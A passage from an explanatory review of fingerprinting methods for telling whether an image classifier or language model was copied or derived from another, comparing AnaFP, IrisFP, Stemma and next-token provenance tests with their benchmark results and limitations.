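The derivation treats the lead as growing linearly, which is accurate only near the boundary. The lower limit also accounts for only the new class and the original one. If a third class scores just below the new class, a modification smaller than ε can still change the label.

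In practice the owner can't examine every possible copy and every independent network. Yang and colleagues estimate the limits from six of each. When they used cautious values for m and L, no probe satisfied both conditions. They had to relax these values until enough probes qualified:

| Quantile used for m / for L | Valid probes | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
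| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

At the medians, about half of the reference networks break each assumption, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the probes. The formula still helps find good probes. Choosing the distance separately for each image produced a higher AUC than giving every probe the same gap between its two highest probabilities, as an owner might do without the theory.

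For fine-tuned copies on CIFAR-10, AnaFP's AUC was 0.979, compared with 0.923 for ADV-TRA and 0.741 for IPGuard. AnaFP's AUC fell to 0.756 for distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one's outputs. The new network doesn't inherit the original's weights, so its decision boundary can differ from the original's much more than a fine-tuned copy's does.

### IrisFP: groups of probes near many classes

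In *IrisFP*, the same four researchers (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tried images where many classes nearly tie. These images are so sensitive that IBSF and SDBF use them as integrity probes, which makes them an odd choice for a lineage test. IrisFP makes them less sensitive by giving one class a clear lead. With C classes, it aims for a probability of 1/C + b for the chosen class and equal probabilities for the others.

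For ten classes they set b = 0.2, which gives the chosen class 30% and each of the others 7.8%, a lead of about 1.35 in raw score. For CIFAR-100 they set b = 0.1, which gives the chosen class 11% and each of the others 0.9%, a lead of about 2.5. The search looks for a small change to a training image that brings the original model's probabilities close to these targets.

Geng and colleagues argue that spreading the remaining probability over many classes increases the top class's lead over the next class without moving the image deep into the top class. For example, if the top class has 40% and the next has 38%, the gap is two percentage points. If nine other classes share the remaining 60% equally, the gap is about 33 points.

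IrisFP then turns each image into a group of five by adding four slightly altered versions, each aimed at a randomly chosen class. The five images are almost the same, so an unrelated network will probably give them all one label. If the recorded labels are all different, that network can match only one of them, while a copy can match all five.

The last step is to select the best groups. The owner makes nine copies of the original, by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training, and trains nine independent networks. For each group, the owner calculates the mean matching rate μ and standard deviation σ over the copies (V) and the independent networks (I), and ranks the groups by Cohen's d, a standard measure of separation:

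(μ_V − μ_I) / √((σ_V² + σ_I²)/2).

The owner keeps the 40 highest-ranked groups and gives each its own threshold, the same number of standard deviations from the mean for copies as from the mean for independent networks. If copies average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and independent networks average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4, two standard deviations from each mean. A suspect then has to match on at least two of the group's five images. The suspect's final score is the share of groups on which it reaches the threshold, and the owner calls it a copy if this score is high enough. In the experiments, requiring 45% to 50% gave the best accuracy.

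### IrisFP's results on five datasets

Geng and colleagues tested each method with 200 queries on 120 modified copies and 120 independent networks. The table gives the AUCs. The first three columns are for a ResNet-18 original, and the last is for a smaller MobileNet-V2. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes in ten classes.

| Dataset | IPGuard | ADV-TRA | IrisFP | IrisFP, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
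| CIFAR-10 | 0.675 | 0.799 | 0.893 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.806 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.721 | 0.845 | 0.940 | 0.963 |
| MNIST | 0.471 | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.874 | 0.934 |

These figures average over six kinds of modification. For copies of the ResNet-18 that had only been fine-tuned, IrisFP's AUC was 0.953 on CIFAR-100 and 0.982 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly lower than that of ADV-TRA, which separated the fine-tuned copies perfectly. Adversarially trained copies were much harder to detect. IrisFP's AUC for them was 0.929 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.545 on TinyImageNet, barely better than guessing.

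The position of the probes contributed little to the improvement over IPGuard. When Geng and colleagues used only single images near many classes, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.691, about the same as IPGuard's 0.675. Selecting the best images raised it to 0.748. Using groups as well as selection raised it to 0.812, and adding separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing probes on known copies and known independent networks, which an owner could probably do with other kinds of probes too.

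The reference copies also resembled the test copies, since three of the six modifications used in the test were also used to make the reference copies. An owner who wrongly guesses how a thief will modify the model may get less benefit from the selection. With one copy and one independent network for reference, the AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.792 instead of 0.916.

### Comparing the methods

ADV-TRA, AnaFP and IrisFP all test IPGuard and ADV-TRA on CIFAR-10. The AUCs they report differ considerably, even though the same four people wrote AnaFP and IrisFP.

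| Method | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.77 | 0.715 | 0.675 |
| ADV-TRA | 1.00 | 0.878 | 0.799 |
| AnaFP | not tested | 0.957 | not tested |
| IrisFP | not tested | not tested | 0.893 |
| Images the original misclassifies | not tested | 0.723 | 0.710 |

In each paper, the new method scored highest. AnaFP's score of 0.957 against IrisFP's 0.893 doesn't show that AnaFP is better, because IPGuard and ADV-TRA also scored lower in the IrisFP experiments. The suspects there were probably harder to tell apart, or the query limit was tighter. The limit of 200 queries would hurt ADV-TRA in particular, since it allows only five paths of 40 images.

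The method in the last row of the table doesn't search for a boundary. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses test images that the original gets wrong. Networks trained separately agree on most images because both are right, but they often make different mistakes. Suppose two networks are each right on 92% of images and disagree on 12%. The original can be right and the other wrong on at most 8% of images. The remaining disagreements, at least 4% of all images, must be among the 8% that the original gets wrong. An image that the original misclassifies therefore distinguishes the networks at least half the time, compared with 12% for a random image.

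This method did about as well as the best published ones on two existing collections of copies and unrelated networks. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tests. They also point out that these methods offer no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so an owner who accuses somebody has to rely on how the test performed on other networks.

### Copies fine-tuned for different classes

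All these tests compare labels, so the suspect model must use the original's classes. Fine-tuning a stolen animal classifier to recognise medical scans replaces those classes, so none of the recorded labels can match. If some classes remain, the owner can use the probes recorded for those, but Geng and colleagues expect the test to become less reliable as the overlap shrinks.

Xu, Wang and colleagues, who earlier developed ADV-TRA, address this case in *Fingerprinting Pre-trained Encoders under Arbitrary Downstream Fine-Tuning via Adversarial Shifting* (2026). They consider a thief who takes an encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features) and adapts it to an unknown task. They optimise the probes using these features instead of the labels, because the features change less when the thief fine-tunes the encoder for new classes.

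## Telling which language model another was built from (Stemma)

The image tests compare predicted classes, but a language model that writes freely has no fixed set of classes. Comparing its text directly can be misleading, because related models may word the same answer differently and unrelated models may begin with the same stock phrase. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin instead use multiple-choice questions, with the four options serving as classes. The owner records the original model's choices and counts how many of them a suspect model repeats.

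### Choosing questions the original gets wrong

The owner starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions on many subjects, and keeps 40. Like Godinot and colleagues' image test, Stemma uses only questions that the original model gets wrong.

But unrelated language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the MMLU answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already used shared mistakes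 to sort language models into groups. But to accuse somebody of copying, an owner needs mistakes that unrelated models rarely make.

Two models can also give the same answer because they favour the same letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found letter preferences in a comparison of 24 models, though the effect depended on one of them, Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang and his co-authors therefore ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under each letter.

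1. Ask the original each question in all four orders and record the log probability of each letter.
2. Keep the question if the original picks the same wrong option in at least three orders, and if that option's average margin over its closest rival isn't negative.
3. Ask an unrelated "background" model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the same questions. Drop any question on which it picks the original's wrong option in two or more orders.
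4. Rank the remaining questions by r − 0.5b. Here r is the original's average margin and b is the share of orders in which the background model agrees with it, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Values of r beyond 2 or −2 count as 2 or −2.
5. Keep the top 40 questions, with the original's wrong option as the recorded answer.

For example, a question with r = 1.5 and b = 1 scores 1.0. A question with a smaller margin (r = 0.8) but a more unusual answer (b = −1) scores 1.3 and ranks higher. The filter in step 2 accepts even small margins, so only the ranking favours wide ones.

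Stemma discards questions that an integrity test would keep. If two letters are equally likely to be the original model's first word, the question is an ideal border input for B3IT, but a fine-tuned copy would fail to give the recorded answer about half the time. Stemma instead favours questions that the original answers confidently but wrongly.

Stemma largely avoids IPGuard's trade-off between more matches on copies and fewer on unrelated networks. The wide margin helps copies keep the original model's answer, while the wrong answer and the background model make unrelated models less likely to match. Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark described below to measure the effect of each stage, with 40 questions each time.

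| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| Random, from those the original gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| Random, from those that pass all the filters | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| Highest-ranked | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Using the ranking adds little to the AUC but detects many more related pairs at the low false-alarm rate. Performance at that rate matters more than the AUC to an owner who might accuse somebody.

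### Scoring a suspect

The owner needs the original's log probabilities to choose the questions, but only text from the suspect. Some models don't answer in the requested format or give the same letter to almost every question, so the owner first tries six prompt wordings on 100 other questions. The owner rejects any wording for which one letter makes up more than 70% of the answers, then picks the one that produces the largest number of readable answers. These trials take 600 queries, more than the test itself.

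The owner then sends the suspect model the 40 chosen questions, each in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the recorded wrong option, and an unreadable answer counts as a mismatch. On one data-centre graphics card, choosing the questions took about four and a half minutes and checking a suspect took 38 seconds.

One comparison shows how much the selection helps. The original model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The related suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba fine-tuned from the original to follow instructions, and the unrelated suspect was Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from a later generation.

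| 40 questions | Related suspect matches | Unrelated suspect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32 | 21 |
| Chosen by Stemma | 39 | 10 |

On the random questions, the unrelated model matched more than half the time, probably because both models often chose the right answer. On the selected questions it matched on 10 of 40, the average for random guessing. For this illustration, the team averaged each model's option probabilities over the four orders and counted one choice per question. An owner who sees only text has to use the 160 separate answers instead.

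### Results on 56 public models

The benchmark has seven groups of eight models, with between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. Each group contains a pretrained model (trained on general text), its instruction-tuned version and six other variants. The pretrained and instruction-tuned models each serve as an original, and the team compares each of these 14 originals with the other 55 models, giving 770 pairs, of which 98 are related. Three of the seven groups are Qwen models, which makes some unrelated pairs hard to tell from related ones.

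The AUC was 0.967. At a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, Stemma found 86 of the 98 related pairs and wrongly flagged no more than 6 of the 672 unrelated ones. Those rates are good enough for investigating one suspect model but not for searching a large collection. If 10 of 1,000 models were copies, the owner would find about nine of them and also flag about ten unrelated models.

Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for fine-tuning, but we can work out a range from the benchmark's make-up. In 44 of the 98 related pairs, the suspect was fine-tuned for a task or domain, in some cases by training only a small set of added weights. Stemma missed 12 related pairs in all, so it found between 73% and 100% of these fine-tuned variants, depending on how many of the misses were among them. The other pairs involve instruction tuning, merged models, quantised models and "distilled" models.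 The distilled models start from the original's own weights and then train on another model's answers, so they don't test whether Stemma can recognise a new network trained to imitate the original.

A second experiment changed how the suspect was deployed. The team ran the seven instruction-tuned models under 11 other settings, including different temperatures, retrieved passages added to the question, and an instruction to play Stephen Hawking. Over 1,260 pairs, the AUC was 0.995, and Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures are higher than in the main test partly because none of these suspects had gone through the further fine-tuning, merging or compression used in the first benchmark, which made them easier to identify.

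Two of the settings told the model to reason step by step, but the standard test allows only 16 tokens per answer, which leaves almost no room for that. If the team kept that limit, the experiment is weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

### Comparing the suspect with control models

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena instead send both models thousands of unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and calculate the share for which both have the same most likely next word (token). A fine-tuned copy should agree with its parent more often than with other models.

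No fixed level of agreement can show that one model was built from another. Among the smaller pretrained models tested, a pair agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. Stemma therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which resemble the original in purpose and ability but are not the suspect's ancestors. The owner claims that the suspect was built from the original only if the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with every control.

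Suppose the suspect agrees with the original on a share μ of T prompts and with one control on a share μ₁. The usual z-test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2q(1 − q)/T), where q = (μ + μ₁)/2.

With μ = 60%, μ₁ = 55% and T = 1,000, z is 2.26. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in the original's favour if the true rates were equal, is about 1.2%. It would be 13% with 250 prompts and below 0.01% with 3,000.

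The owner repeats the test for every control and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and a 5% significance level, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This is stricter than necessary because the original has to beat every control, so requiring each p-value to be below 0.05 would already limit the chance of a false claim to 5%.

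That 5% accounts only for chance in the owner's choice of prompts. The results clearly show that it doesn't cover the chance that an independently trained model resembles the original more than the controls do. Precision is the share of claimed derivations that are correct, and recall is the share of true derivations that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
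|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The larger models in these tests have 1 to 4 billion weights and the smaller ones under 1 billion. Using more prompts finds more of the true derivations but lowers precision, because the test also starts to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. In these tests, the owner has to work out which of many pretrained models is the parent. When Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. However, they chose the false parents at random, whereas an owner is more likely to suspect a model that behaves like the original.

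The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which include medical and coding models. A coding model agrees with another coding model more than with general ones, so general controls make two unrelated coding models look as if one was built from the other. If a control was itself secretly built from the original, the test can miss a true copy, because the control agrees with the copy nearly as often as the original does.

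The labels in these tests may also contain errors. Many come from tags that developers add to their own models on the sharing site Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (2026), which compares models' weights, takes its ground truth from documentation by the organisations that published the models instead of from these tags, because the purpose of a lineage test is to check the tags.

### Why the prompt format matters

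On the Stemma benchmark, next-word agreement reached an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. Most of the suspects were chat models, and chat software wraps each prompt in a template that marks it as a user's message and may add hidden instructions. A pretrained original given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" might continue with "manuscript", while a chat model made from it might start a reply, such as "It looks like your sentence is incomplete". Their first words would then differ even though one model came from the other.

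When Zhang and colleagues removed the templates and sent every model the plain text, the AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. Two models with nearly the same weights can therefore look unrelated or closely related depending on the template. An owner testing a chat service usually can't remove its template. Stemma has an advantage there because its multiple-choice answers depend much less on how a reply begins, and its AUC was almost the same with and without templates.

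The comparison leaves out the older method's control models, which are an important part of it. Zhang and colleagues scored the method by raw agreement alone. With plain text and a 1% false-alarm rate, this score detected 87.8% of related pairs for pretrained originals and 93.9% for instruction-tuned ones, but only 81.6% when one threshold was used for both. The usual level of agreement evidently differs between originals, and the controls are meant to correct for this. With them, the older method might have matched or beaten Stemma's 89.8% on plain text. Controls probably couldn't have helped much when the formats differed, because the template had already removed most of the matches.

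### How far the results carry over

A method's AUC depends heavily on the benchmark. ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers change when the prompt is changed, scored 0.617 on Stemma's benchmark. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.721 for ZeroPrint on LeaFBench, a benchmark that several teams have used. Methods that use only text scored between 0.58 and 0.81 there. *SetPrint* didn't test Stemma, so Stemma's AUC of 0.967 can't be compared with those figures.

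In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), ZeroPrint did better still, at 0.913, and the paper's own method averaged 0.986 over four original models. Like Stemma, this method uses MMLU questions and compares answer letters, but the owner adds an optimised string of text that pushes the original model from its usual answer to one it would normally be unlikely to give. When the string pushed too hard, unrelated models also gave the chosen answer.

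The AUC and the detection rate at 1% false alarms also use thresholds that researchers can only work out after seeing all the scores, but an owner has to fix one beforehand. Chen (2026) did this in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* for a different signal, the number of tokens a service counts in each prompt. The threshold separated 12 pairs of models perfectly. Of 12 new pairs, six gave too little usable data, and the threshold missed two of the four related pairs among the rest. This was a small test of a weaker signal, but a threshold for Stemma could fail in the same way on models unlike those used to set it.

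Stemma's benchmark also includes no models with more than 14 billion weights, and Stemma may work less well for the most capable models. A stronger original model makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer questions to choose from, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that other strong models will share more of those mistakes.

Nobody adapted the suspect models to evade the test, either. Zhang and colleagues warn that a thief who expects MMLU questions could change how a stolen model answers them. The thief wouldn't need to know which 40 questions the owner chose. Every recorded answer is wrong, so training the stolen model on the correct answers to the whole public set would remove many of the matches. A developer who only wanted a better MMLU score might remove them by accident.

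Private questions would make this harder. Replacing MMLU with either of two public sets of common-sense questions reduced the share of related pairs found from 87.8% to 71.4% or 58.2%, so an owner can't assume a private set will work as well as MMLU. Wu and colleagues keep their optimised prompts secret instead. They simulated an attacker who obtained half of the prompts and trained the copy to stop giving the recorded answers. The leaked prompts eventually stopped working, but the copy still gave the recorded answers to some of the remaining prompts. It did so at least 70% of the time when the owner had scattered the optimised text through each question.

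### Derived does not mean unauthorised

Nikolić and colleagues describe a company that releases a model under a licence and a startup that fine-tunes it while claiming to have trained its own from scratch. A strong match between the two models would be evidence against the startup's claim. Whether the startup broke the licence depends on the licence's terms, and many licences allow fine-tuning. A match does not establish theft either, since the related models in Stemma's benchmark are public variants of published models.

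A match also doesn't show which model came first, and both may have been built from the same third model. If two companies each fine-tune the same open model with permission, either one could test the other's model and get a match.

A suspect model may match the original without containing any of the original's weights. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from a Mistral model. The AUC for telling the Llama 2 model apart from models unrelated to the Mistral model rose from 0.31 to 0.88 after this training. The Mistral model's owner might object to this use of its answers, but that would be a different complaint from unauthorised fine-tuning.

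Zhang and colleagues describe their scores as statistical evidence of a possible relationship, not proof of ownership or unauthorised reuse, and warn that a false accusation could cause legal and reputational harm. They advise owners to check a score against the models' documentation, licences and development records before acting on it.
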